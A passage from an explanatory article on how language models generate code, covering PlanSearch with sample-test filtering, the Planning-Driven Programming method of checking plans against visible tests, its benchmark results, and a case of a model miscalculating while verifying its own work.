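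Someone still has to pick the correct program from the hundreds generated. When the researchers discarded programs that failed the sample tests, 20 attempts with PlanSearch did as well as 200 had without this filtering. Variety is most useful where such tests exist. With PlanSearch, the reasoning model o1-mini gained only half a percentage point over ordinary repeated attempts, although at 90.8% it had little room to improve.

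### Checking the plan against sample tests

A model can test a plan before writing any code. In *Planning-Driven Programming*, Lei, Chang and colleagues (2025) have a model write a plan and then work through it step by step on each visible test, recording the result of every step. The model writes the program only after the plan gives the expected answers. If the program fails a visible test, the system prints the program's intermediate values, and the model compares them with the ones it worked out from the plan.

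In the second-smallest-element problem, a plan that checks only the list's length before sorting gives 1 for the sample case [1, 1]. The expected answer is None, so testing the plan on this case reveals the mistake. If the only sample were [5, 1, 4, 3, 2], the plan would give the correct answer, 2, and the mistake would go unnoticed.

With GPT-4o, the method scored 98.2% on HumanEval, 59.3% on LiveCodeBench and 34.7% on CodeContests. The paper reports gains of up to 16.4% over the best earlier methods. These results are for the whole workflow, in which tests guide both the plan and the code repairs, so they don't show what the plan would add without tests.

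The model also does the checking itself, and it can miscalculate. In one trace that Halim and colleagues examined, Qwen3-14B tested a function that converts file sizes to bytes. It calculated 1.5 × 1024³ as 1,990,659,072 and marked the case as correct, but the right answer is 1,610,612,736. Running the finished program on the same case and comparing its output with the expected answer from the problem text would avoid this kind of error.
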